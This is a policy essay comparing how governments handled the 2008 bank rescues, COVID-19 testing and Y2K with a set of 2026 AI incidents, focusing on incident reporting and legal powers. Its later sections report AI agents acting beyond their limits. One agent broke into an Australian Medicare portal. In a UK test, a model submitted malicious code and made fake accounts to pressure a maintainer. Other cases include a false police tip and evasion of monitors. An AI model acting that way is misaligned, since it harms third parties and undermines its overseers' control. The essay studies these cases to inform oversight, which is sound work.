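| Lending to Bear Stearns, March 2008 | Authority to lend, a method from the Doomsday Book | Data: one night with the firm's books | Probably not, though the Fed might have set tougher terms |
| Letting Lehman fail, September 2008 | Six months of access, skilled staff | A prepared loan or wind-down, and a power to take over the firm | Perhaps, if Paulson had accepted the political cost |
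| Lending to AIG, September 2008 | Authority to lend | Data on the firm's cash needs before the final weekend | Probably not the rescue, but perhaps who paid for it |
| Planning to buy bad assets with the $700 billion fund, September 2008 | A list of options, good economists | A tested way to buy, and staff to do it | Perhaps, though Congress might still have refused to buy bank shares |
| Waiting five months to nationalise Northern Rock, 2007–08 | A warning from the 2004 exercise | A power to take over a failing bank, and enough staff | Probably, but it would not have stopped the queues |
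| Releasing the CDC test kit, February 2020 | Scientific expertise, a failed quality check | Production expertise, an independent checker | Very likely |
| Making US laboratories wait for FDA approval, February 2020 | Authority, expert reviewers | Data on how many laboratories were testing | Probably, by a week or more |
| Approving Korean companies' kits, February 2020 | Authority, a plan, willing companies | Time for long trials | Probably not |
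| Ranking US government systems for Y2K repair, 1997–99 | Budget control, programmers | Complete lists of the systems | Probably, by starting repairs earlier |
| Examining banks for Y2K, 1996–99 | Examiners, a right to inspect, enforcement powers | Little | Not applicable |

Officials lacked data in four of these decisions, a worked-out plan in two, a legal power in the Northern Rock case and production experience at the CDC. Governments could have filled several of these gaps beforehand with little effort. The FDA needed a weekly telephone call, the CDC needed three outside laboratories to try its kit, and the US Treasury needed to rehearse an auction with invented prices.

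The last column is guesswork. It looks firmer than it is because everyone now knows which kit failed and which firm collapsed, so the missing capacity stands out. Even after his team had interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed about 35 million pages, Valukas (2010) told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* that no single government action would clearly have saved Lehman. He claimed only that acting sooner would have given more chances of a softer landing.

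Ten decisions are also too few to separate the causes. Each of the five capacities can be present or absent, which allows 32 combinations even before counting politics and luck, and ten cases can cover less than a third of them. The cases are also not independent, because much the same people dealt with Lehman and AIG within three days.

These cases are also famous, so they probably include too few crises that officials handled well with modest means. If supervisors quietly talked a bank into raising capital in 2007, for example, there was no public inquiry. Accounts of success are biased too. GAO's report on the lessons of Y2K relied partly on a meeting of 22 people, many of whom had worked on the problem, and on written lessons from nine of the 24 large agencies. GAO did not check whether the agencies' lessons were valid.

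Comparing similar cases avoids some of these problems. Britain took five months to deal with Northern Rock but, after passing a new law, only a weekend to deal with Bradford & Bingley. South Korea had no power to approve unlicensed tests in an emergency in 2015, but it had gained that power by 2020 and approved one within weeks. American officials knew far more about Y2K repairs at banks, which they could inspect, than at drug firms, which they could only survey. In the British and Korean cases, officials had also learned from the earlier crisis, so the new powers do not explain all of the improvement. The CDC's two tests are less open to this objection because the good one came first. Stephen Lindstrom developed a good flu test in 2009 in a laboratory that made tests every year, and a faulty coronavirus test in 2020 in a laboratory that did not.

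### The weakest link

It is tempting to read the table as showing that expertise, data and authority are links in a chain, each worth little without the others. Suppose a supervisor scores 9 out of 10 for expertise, 9 for data and 1 for authority. If the capacities simply add up, the supervisor has 19 points out of 30 and should do a fair job. If the weakest link decides, the result is

min(9, 9, 1) = 1,

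and hiring more experts would achieve nothing.

The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required both new legal powers and an analysis of the companies' finances. In July 2008 Congress gave officials the power to support the two mortgage companies or take control of them. But that month the regulator was still describing both as adequately capitalised, and Paulson did not know whether they were solvent. On 28 July he told his staff to find out. A Morgan Stanley team went through the companies' books and, according to Swagel, reported in August that both looked deeply insolvent. The government took them over on 7 September.

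American COVID-19 testing in February 2020 is another example. Stanford's laboratory had a working test but lacked the FDA's permission to use it, and the FDA did not know how few laboratories were testing.

Lehman is harder to classify. Valukas concluded that the Fed had the skills to regulate a firm like Lehman but not the authority, and that the SEC had the authority but perhaps not the skills. Each agency fits the chain when taken separately, but together they had all three capacities and still did not act. In October 2007 the SEC's staff learned that Lehman was more than 20 percent over a risk limit that it had recently raised and had promised "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". The staff asked whether Lehman had told its senior people and took no further action. Lehman ended the breach by raising the limit again.

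The SEC's supervision programme was voluntary, so its authority was weaker than Valukas makes it sound, but the prospect of European supervision gave the agency a real threat to use. In February 2008 its chairman, Christopher Cox, told a Senate committee that the programme let the SEC act quickly on weaknesses at the parent companies. His successor, Mary Schapiro, later said the programme had never had adequate staff and that the SEC "could have pushed the limits of our authority", Courthouse News reported. The SEC seems to have been short of both skill and determination. Sharing information with the Fed would have helped with the shortage of skill but might have done little to make the agency more determined.

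Other cases do not fit the chain at all, because officials found substitutes for what they lacked. The Fed had hardly any data on Bear Stearns but lent anyway. The Treasury had no power designed to stop a run on money market funds, so its lawyers relied on a 1934 law about the dollar instead.

The Treasury also had no power to make banks accept government capital in October 2008, so, according to Swagel, it offered terms so good that refusing would have been unwise. Banks paid 5 percent a year on the government's shares for the first five years and 9 percent after that, and could keep paying dividends to their other shareholders. The Treasury worked out the terms in four days, the nine largest banks agreed on 13 October, and by late January it had put $194.2 billion into 317 banks. Swagel accepts that the Treasury paid more than the investor Warren Buffett had for his stake in Goldman Sachs,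 a cost that fell on taxpayers.

A missing capacity therefore made acting slower, riskier or more expensive more often than it prevented a decision. It stopped people completely when they had nothing to bargain with, as with the American laboratories that needed the FDA's permission. The chain describes the laboratories' position well but overstates the problem for a treasury with hundreds of billions of dollars.

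### Using other people's knowledge

Research on companies has found that an organisation needs some knowledge of its own to make use of anyone else's. This suggests that hiring outside experts, as governments did in all three crises, is not enough, though some critics of permanent technical staff think it is.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) named this ability and defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows, because people learn by connecting new ideas to ones they already have. In one study they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students who were new to programming.

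Some of this knowledge is technical, and some is about how the organisation works and who knows what. Cohen and Levinthal think a firm cannot quickly gain the second kind by hiring people or consultants, and they cite evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to settle in. The British Treasury faced this problem in 2008, when it recruited most of its extra staff after the largest bank rescues.

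One well-informed person is not enough either. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. At the CDC, Lindstrom understood the test, but most of his centre's leaders were not laboratory scientists, so they trusted his team instead of questioning it.

Neglect can also reinforce itself. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss the signs that it should start again, and catching up gets more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". Similarly, before 2007 the British Treasury's small team thought a banking crisis was very unlikely, so it gave little priority to preparing for one and stayed small.

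Cohen and Levinthal were explaining why companies spend money on research, so their work supports the argument about government crises only by analogy. They also warn that a group that shares too much specialised knowledge may start to reject ideas from outside. This may partly explain why the CDC did not prepare the German coronavirus test as a backup, although its officials gave other reasons.

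The political scientist Donald Kettl studied the same problem in government contracting, including programmes to clean up toxic waste sites and produce nuclear weapons. In *Sharing Power* (Kettl, 1994), he found that the government had largely been a poor judge of private markets. He wanted it to become a "smart buyer", which is much the same as an informed buyer. In *Contracting Fairness* (Kettl, 2016), he told a House subcommittee that a smart buyer needs skilled employees to specify what it wants, choose a good supplier and check what it gets.

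One of his examples was a company that checked the backgrounds of people applying for government jobs. Its pay depended partly on how many clearances it approved, and it certified checks as complete when they were not. The British Treasury created a milder version of this risk at Northern Rock when it offered Goldman Sachs a success fee without defining success.

The US Treasury planned to buy bad assets through reverse auctions, in which sellers compete by offering lower prices. Mortgage securities differ so much that a badly designed auction would attract the worst of them. Academic auction experts helped with the design, but Swagel recalls that staff at the outside firm hired to run the auctions did not seem to understand why it mattered, and he admits that the Treasury was giving the firm mixed signals. The department's economists could see the problem, but hiring a firm could not make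 up for the department's own indecision.

By the end of October the Treasury's team thought the auctions could work. They would have started in December with a few hundred million dollars and grown to $5–10 billion a month. The Treasury thought it had to buy at least $200 billion of assets to make a difference, which would have taken 20 to 40 months at that rate. Paulson cancelled the auctions, mainly to keep money in reserve for the banks. A trial run in the spring could have shown how slow the auctions would be before he asked Congress for the money.

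Kelman, who also writes on federal procurement, argues, however, that a buyer does not need to know how to make what it is buying, and that specifying, choosing and managing a contract take different skills from building computers or schools. This is true of most purchases, but advice in a crisis is an exception, because officials often have to understand the problem before they can say what advice they want. Morgan Stanley did well with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because Paulson could put his question simply and had several weeks.

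Kettl says contractors also give a government flexibility, extra expertise and short-term capacity. But he warns that relying on them too heavily for long-term work can erode the government's own ability to do it.

### Experts with something to gain

Many people who understand an industry have worked in it or hope to, and they may favour it. People suspected Paulson, who had come from Goldman Sachs, of looking after Wall Street. Swagel says this was easy to believe but wrong, though Swagel worked for Paulson.

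The AIG rescue is better evidence of the danger. In 2010 a panel Congress had set up to oversee the rescue fund concluded that the government could have pressed private firms to share the cost (Luhby 2010, *AIG bailout spared Wall Street, watchdog says*). According to Insurance Times' *Two banks with self-interest said private bailout not possible*, the government had relied on two banks for the view that a private rescue was impossible. Both would have been among the largest beneficiaries of a public rescue.

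The Fed replied that no better alternative was workable during the worst panic in modern history (HuffPost's *Feds Didn't Do Enough To Avoid 'Poisonous' AIG Bailout*). The panel's chairman, Elizabeth Warren, accepted that a private rescue might have been impossible but said the government should have tried everything else before spending public money. She was probably right that officials should have asked more people, although they had only four days. The banks may also have been right, but officials had no easy way to tell. They would have had one if somebody without a stake in AIG had been following its collateral payments that summer.

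Permanent government staff have loyalties too. Swagel writes that the examiners who had overseen Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for years were slow to accept that the companies were insolvent. The head of the agency would have found it awkward to overrule them, so the Treasury spent time persuading them. In that case the outsiders from Morgan Stanley had less reason to defend old judgements. Because the two groups have different interests, using both seems safer than relying on either, provided that the officials in charge know enough to compare their advice.

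### Politics and leadership

Lehman is the best case for the view that capacity mattered less than politics. From March until 13 September, staff at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board studied Lehman's cash position and ways to help it, including loans to replace any short-term borrowing it lost. Ball found that senior officials had seen much of this work. In June the Fed's vice chairman, Donald Kohn, wrote to Bernanke that the question was "when and how" Lehman would go out of business, "not whether". Yet on the Sunday that Barclays pulled out, the New York Fed's general counsel told Lehman's executives that the firm had to file for bankruptcy, and should do so by midnight, although the Fed had no power to order this.

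Lehman's executives had begun planning to wind the firm down over six months. They gave up when they realised that the Fed would not lend them the money to do it. Ball thinks Paulson was worried about the politics of another bailout, and the evidence supports Ball's view.

But Ball gives a second reason: officials underestimated the damage. Bernanke later said he had expected a calamity, but Ball finds that this does not match what officials said shortly before the bankruptcy, or at the Fed's policy meeting the day after it. If Ball is right, Paulson was weighing political harm he could easily imagine against economic harm he could not. Swagel says the Treasury could hardly have known that one money market fund would lose so much on Lehman's debt. A list of Lehman's main lenders might have warned officials there. It might not have changed Paulson's mind, but it would have made the case for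 saving the firm much stronger.

The Y2K work is the best evidence that leadership mattered. GAO named the federal government's leadership, commitment and coordination among the main reasons for the effort's success, along with steady bipartisan oversight by Congress. The people GAO consulted had an incentive to praise their own efforts, but progress was slow until the president, his budget office and Congress all pushed agencies harder, and then the pace more than doubled.

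Leaders could do this because they had about two years left, which was enough time to get agencies to list their systems, rehire retired programmers and bring in independent checkers. Paulson had four days between Lehman's bankruptcy and the guarantee for money market funds. Leaders cannot build capacity that quickly, so he had to rely on powers and staff that already existed.

Technical capacity did not guarantee good decisions either. British ministers had much better COVID data in autumn 2020 than in the spring, but according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry they were still slow to act.

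### The danger of powers kept in reserve

Officials might be tempted to overuse a standing emergency power. The Fed did not use its emergency lending power for about 70 years, then used it repeatedly in 2008. Critics can point out that officials decided for themselves what the power allowed, under great pressure and with little time for anyone to object.

Relying on new laws also risks abuse, because frightened people write them. The Treasury's first request to Congress for a rescue fund, in September 2008, would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress improved the proposal by removing that provision and adding extensive oversight, but this took two weeks.

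Narrow powers can also encourage officials to stretch the law, as the Treasury did with its currency fund and the Fed did when it treated a pool of fees as a guarantee. A clear power with clear limits would have left them less room for interpretation.

The FDA's emergency power did harm by holding back hospitals' own tests, while South Korean officials used a similar rule to invite companies to apply. Lawmakers should probably be more careful with emergency powers that stop others from acting, because officials can do damage with them just by being slow.

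Good limits need not cause much delay. When governors were missing, the Fed's rule for emergency loans required a unanimous vote and a written explanation to Congress. The Fed still approved the Bear Stearns loan the morning after the firm said it was running out of cash.

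## What governments could see and do in the AI incidents of 2026

Between April and December 2026, governments had to respond to five AI incidents. None did nearly as much damage as the crises of 2008 and 2020, but they show how soon officials learned of a problem, who could tell them what it meant, and what the law let them do about it.

### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or someone's misuse of one, causes or nearly causes serious harm and calls for a response within hours or days. In October 2026, three US agencies defined something narrower in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running programs or sending messages. The agencies were the standards agency NIST, acting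 through its AI testing centre CAISSI (earlier called CAISI); the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which defends civilian federal networks. The document uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" where most people would write AI, but its definitions fit the agents that companies already run.

Under those definitions, a *control incident* happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so breaks limits its operator set, even implicitly, or escapes human oversight. A *near miss* is an event that falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

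Suppose a company asks an agent to check invoices. If the agent pays them with a company card it found in a shared folder, that is a control incident. If it finds the card but the task ends before it pays anyone, that is a near miss. If a fraudster hides a message in an invoice telling the agent to send him money, and it does, the agencies count the payment as instructed because an adversary directed it. It could still be an AI incident, but the company's problem is fraud and an agent that is too easily fooled.

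The agencies also separate control incidents, in which the AI is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into somebody's server. CISA had earlier thought of AI mainly as a target. SecurityWeek reported that CISA once ran an exercise with more than 50 experts on attacks against AI systems and the information they hold.

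Only two of the five events of 2026 were control incidents: the breach of an Australian health portal and a British test that went wrong. In the other three, people learned of a new ability or discovery that might help attackers, but no agent had overstepped its instructions. A government watching only for misbehaving agents would have missed those three.

### Claude Mythos and the banks

In April Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), released Claude Mythos. The think tank IFP describes Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as significantly better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks autonomously. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work on AI, says that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of AI and technology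 companies about security shortly before the release. It says Bessent then called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. IFP puts that meeting, which the Federal Reserve joined, in the days after the release, when the White House was also hastily assembling a task force.

Bessent needed no legal power to invite bankers to a meeting, and they had good reason to come. CISA, which would have to help power companies and hospitals defend themselves, was in a worse position. IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the release. IFP was arguing for a much larger CAISSI budget, so it had a reason to stress how unready the government was, but whether CISA had access is a simple fact that is hard to exaggerate.

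CAISI had the technical staff to judge the model and voluntary agreements with several developers to test their models. But neither the companies nor the rest of the government had to act on its findings, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Politico, which Transformer cites, named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. None was from CAISI, though its head held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

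By the summer the Commerce Department had found that it could use export controls, which it had mostly applied to chips and the machines that make them, to restrict foreign access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The Treasury's lawyers had similarly stretched the use of a 1934 currency fund in 2008. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The government had expertise, access and authority, but they were split between different offices, as they had been between the SEC and the Fed at Lehman.

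### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

In November, a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show what happened next. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

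| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the breach on record by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
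| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach is public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, and then took another 29 days to write to Services Australia. It sent the message at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's team found it the following afternoon during a daily check and began testing the flaw after the weekend.

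The flaw let anyone send instructions to the server through its public reporting page without a password. Services Australia had staff who could confirm the flaw and start repairs, and they did both within five days. They were less able to check OpenAI's assurance that its review had found no evidence of access to patients' records. They could look for traces on their own server, but OpenAI held the full record of the agent's steps.

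Services Australia controlled the server but seems not to have noticed the intrusion itself. That lapse is forgivable if the agent's requests looked like ordinary traffic to a public page. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected.

OpenAI reported the breach 29 days after recording it. The delay did little damage here, but it would have mattered far more if the agent had started something that spread. A harm that doubles every three days grows about 800-fold in 29 days.

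Australian officials could fix their own server without anybody's permission, but they had less control over OpenAI. Government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready to. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

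### The British test

In July, the operator was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was running a hacking challenge for several of the frontier models it tests. The first sign of trouble came on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Staff then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge and found that in 10 of them an agent had acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises these figures from the report that AISI published on 4 August.

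AISI (2026) reports that in the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The code was not accepted, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

By Anthropic's own count, Mythos 5 went outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs (21 percent). At that rate, a tester who ran the challenge three times would have had a roughly even chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.79^3 ≈ 0.49). AISI could find the pattern because it had run the test many times and kept the records.

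This is the only one of the five cases in which one body had the evidence, the people to interpret it and the power to stop the activity. AISI could also run experiments to investigate the cause. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked no less often. This work took longer, and AISI published its explanation on 23 October, 87 days after it noticed the leak. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic analysed the episode separately and also judged the behaviour severe.

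AISI had also helped to cause the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it accepted that its choices "to some degree" enabled what happened. A testing body has to switch off such filters because tests with them on show little of what a model could do without them. It does not have to connect the model to the whole internet, and AISI has since tightened its test systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) reported the incident the day after AISI disclosed it. AISI was investigating itself and had an obvious reason to go easy, so it counts somewhat in its favour that it published numbers that made it look careless.

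### The PHP flaws

By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October its maintainers were preparing to fix two of several flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Either flaw could let a stranger run commands on a server without a password. People who find such flaws normally keep them secret until a fix is ready, but *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these two leaked one day before the planned release.

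The PHP Foundation, which helps to maintain the language, had found one of the flaws in 2024 but could not agree on a fix, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). The British Treasury's 2004 exercise had also ended with officials aware of a gap that nobody had a deadline to close.

Fixes for the PHP vulnerabilities came out on 21 October, and CISA told everyone to install them that day. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (Hale, 2026) reports that CISA had not yet seen any attacks. Dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline instead of waiting. On Monday 26 October, CISA added the vulnerabilities to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting and gave civilian federal agencies until Thursday to deal with them.

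During those days nobody could say with confidence whether the attacks were working:

- Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes.
- Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, answered that such reports did not hold up. Barnes was criticising a company that had cited them to justify shipping fixes early.
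- Two large security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims.
- CISA's own listing settled little, because the agency counts failed attempts as exploitation and would not say which kind it had seen (Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).
- On 28 October Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.

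CISA was right to act before this was clear. Installing a fix takes little effort, and proof of a successful attack comes only after someone has been harmed.

CISA's order bound only civilian federal agencies, and CISA could only urge everyone else to follow it. The order also depended on agencies knowing where they used PHP, and Greig found it unclear how many federal systems ran it. CISA advised organisations to make an inventory. Every agency's Y2K work also began with an inventory, but agencies had years to do it then.

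By early December people were asking whether they had overreacted, much as they had in January 2000. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether it was a "real emergency or mass hysteria". The security firm Censys found that about a week after the fixes came out, just over 10 million of the 42 million PHP services visible on the internet had installed them. If the fixes alone had prevented disaster, the other 30 million or so services would have suffered visible damage. The flaws were probably harder to exploit than people feared, though some attackers may have got in unnoticed. Many of the unpatched systems also run versions so old that nobody can easily update them.

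### The lattice papers

Governments are replacing much of today's encryption because a large quantum computer could break it. The main American replacements, the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards, depend on lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given spot in hundreds of dimensions.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model had found on such problems. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which means the computation needed grows far more slowly with problem size than the exponential rate designers hope for.

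The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an outside panel, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the two US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised everyone to carry on with the move to the new encryption. Anthropic published on the last day of November and the panel's assessment is dated the same month, so its members had almost certainly seen the papers beforehand. On 3 December NIST announced in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and still had confidence in its standards.

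Much of this speed was possible because a computer program had checked the proofs. Nobody had to take Anthropic's word that they were correct, so experts could start immediately on what the proofs meant for real systems. NIST also had its own specialists, who had spent years choosing the standards. No official needed emergency powers, because the right response was to say clearly that the plan had not changed.

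In the same week, US officials also urged a faster switch, but their reason was unpublished discoveries about encryption in use now. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Outsiders can't test that judgement as they could test Anthropic's proofs. A House subcommittee has scheduled a hearing on the subject for 10 December, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* page. The page lists four witnesses, who come from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute. None is from the agencies that would have to respond.

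### How long each step took

For each episode, the table shows the time from the event until a government knew about it, and from then until a technical judgement and a first official step. The starting events are of different kinds, so the comparison is rough.

| Episode | Time to notice | Time to a technical judgement | Time to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | None; officials were asking before the release | CISA still without access after weeks | Bank meeting the same day or within days; export controls by the summer |
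| Medicare portal | 83 days, plus a day and a half before anyone read the email | 5 days | 5 days or less to start repairs; 14 to a public statement |
| British test | AISI's own staff saw the leak on 28 July | 7 days for what happened, 87 for why | 7 days to a public report |
| PHP flaws | A leak the day before the fixes | Over 5 days, on whether attacks were working | Advice on the day of the fixes, an order 5 days later |
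| Lattice papers | None; Anthropic published them | The same day for the panel, 3 days for NIST | 3 days to a public statement |

Once officials knew about a problem, they usually had a working judgement and a first response within a week. The longest delay by far came before the Australian government knew of the breach. The government confirmed the flaw 88 days after the breach, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI's email arrived. More staff at Services Australia could have shortened only the remaining five days.

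Mythos is the exception. Officials knew about the model from the start, but the agency that most needed to understand it could not use it, which suggests that early warning is not enough.

These five are also only the cases that became public. OpenAI found the Medicare breach months later, because it went looking. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also reached Census and SEC data and had tried to hack an education website. If an agent oversteps once in a million runs, a billion runs would produce about a thousand such cases, most of them presumably trivial. Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases the companies have missed, or have found and not disclosed.

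### What is different from a bank run or an epidemic

In 2008 the New York Fed also depended on a single company, AIG, for the facts, but AIG had to come forward because it wanted a loan. OpenAI wanted nothing from Services Australia, and a company whose agent has broken into someone's computer has several reasons to stay quiet. This is the best argument for legally requiring companies to report such incidents.

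The victim's records are a poor substitute for the operator's. They may show that somebody broke in, but the operator's records show that an agent did it, what it had been asked to do and where else it went. A government that investigates only from the victim's side will probably see an ordinary hack. South Korea, by contrast, could find an infected person by testing that person, whatever anybody else chose to disclose.

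A virus has to spread from person to person, but a company can start thousands of copies of an agent at once, all with the same faults. Once somebody publishes a working attack on a flaw like those in PHP, anyone can use it against every unpatched server that day. The doubling times that mattered so much in March 2020 would give officials little idea of how long they had.

Copying also helps defenders. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch off every copy at once, which nobody could do with COVID-19. It can also search old records for the same behaviour elsewhere, which is how the Medicare breach came to light. The developer loses both advantages if someone obtains the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs it privately. The October practices therefore call for developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent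 could copy the weights.

Finally, an agent can act in a country where its operator has no staff and the local government has little leverage. Lehman's collapse also crossed borders, but through subsidiaries that regulators in London and New York could name in advance. In the Medicare case, an American company's agent entered an Australian server before dawn. The Australian prime minister's main recourse against OpenAI was to describe the breach in a speech at the United Nations and tell its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. American politicians have not settled what their own law requires in such cases. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats signalled they wanted new rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

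## The information and legal powers an AI incident would require

Officials depended on OpenAI both for the first notice of the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and for the record of what its agent had done.

Officials facing an AI incident would want to hear about it quickly, read a record of what the agent did, test the model themselves, find out where else copies are running, and reach the people affected. If the company refused to help, officials would need legal power to get this information, and perhaps to stop the system. By December 2026 governments had some of this access and authority, but most of the American arrangements were voluntary.

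### Prompt notice

American developers still largely decide what to report, when and how, as Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that limit that choice, while US federal agencies have relied on non-binding guidance.

| Rules | Who receives the report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one that has killed or injured someone | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to any suitable authority, if lives are at immediate risk |
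| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office | A "serious incident", such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property | "Without undue delay" |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | NIST, the NSA and CISA | A control incident or near miss | Voluntary |

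Developers that sign the EU's code of practice accept more exact deadlines. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The EU can also fine a developer that fails to report up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

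The reporting thresholds matter more than the deadlines. Under California's law, a developer must report losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights, only if somebody dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident. An agent that breaks into a company and reads its files would normally meet none of these thresholds.

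In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the think tank GovAI, California officials said the breach did not meet their reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered this breach but might not cover the next one. That is plausible because the Act's definition also depends on harm. A break-in that does no damage can be as informative as one that does. GovAI wants the laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use.

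The federal practices include near misses, but official descriptions of an incident are inconsistent. The joint document counts an agent's uninstructed actions whether or not they affect anyone outside the company, while the NSA's (2026) announcement of it refers to "real-world impacts". A developer whose agent escaped its limits but stayed within the company's systems could reasonably conclude from the announcement that it had nothing to report.

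Reporting deadlines also start only when the company finds out about an incident. OpenAI had the Medicare breach on record 54 days after it happened, and wrote to Services Australia 29 days later. A 72-hour rule would have cut the total delay from 83 days to 57, and a 15-day rule would have cut it to 69. Only an earlier search of OpenAI's records could have brought the delay below 54 days. Most of the delay also came before the company knew when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

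A reporting law therefore needs to require developers to look for incidents. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Chris Painter, who runs the testing organisation METR, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their agents during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The federal agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone.

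If the researchers are right, a law that required every near miss to be reported within 72 hours could overwhelm the office receiving the reports, as applications overwhelmed the FDA's test reviewers in the spring of 2020. Officials could avoid this by asking for urgent notice of serious incidents and a periodic summary of the rest. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes formal notification of a government body from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. A summary that arrives three months late can still contribute to that exchange, but it can't help someone trying to stop an agent.

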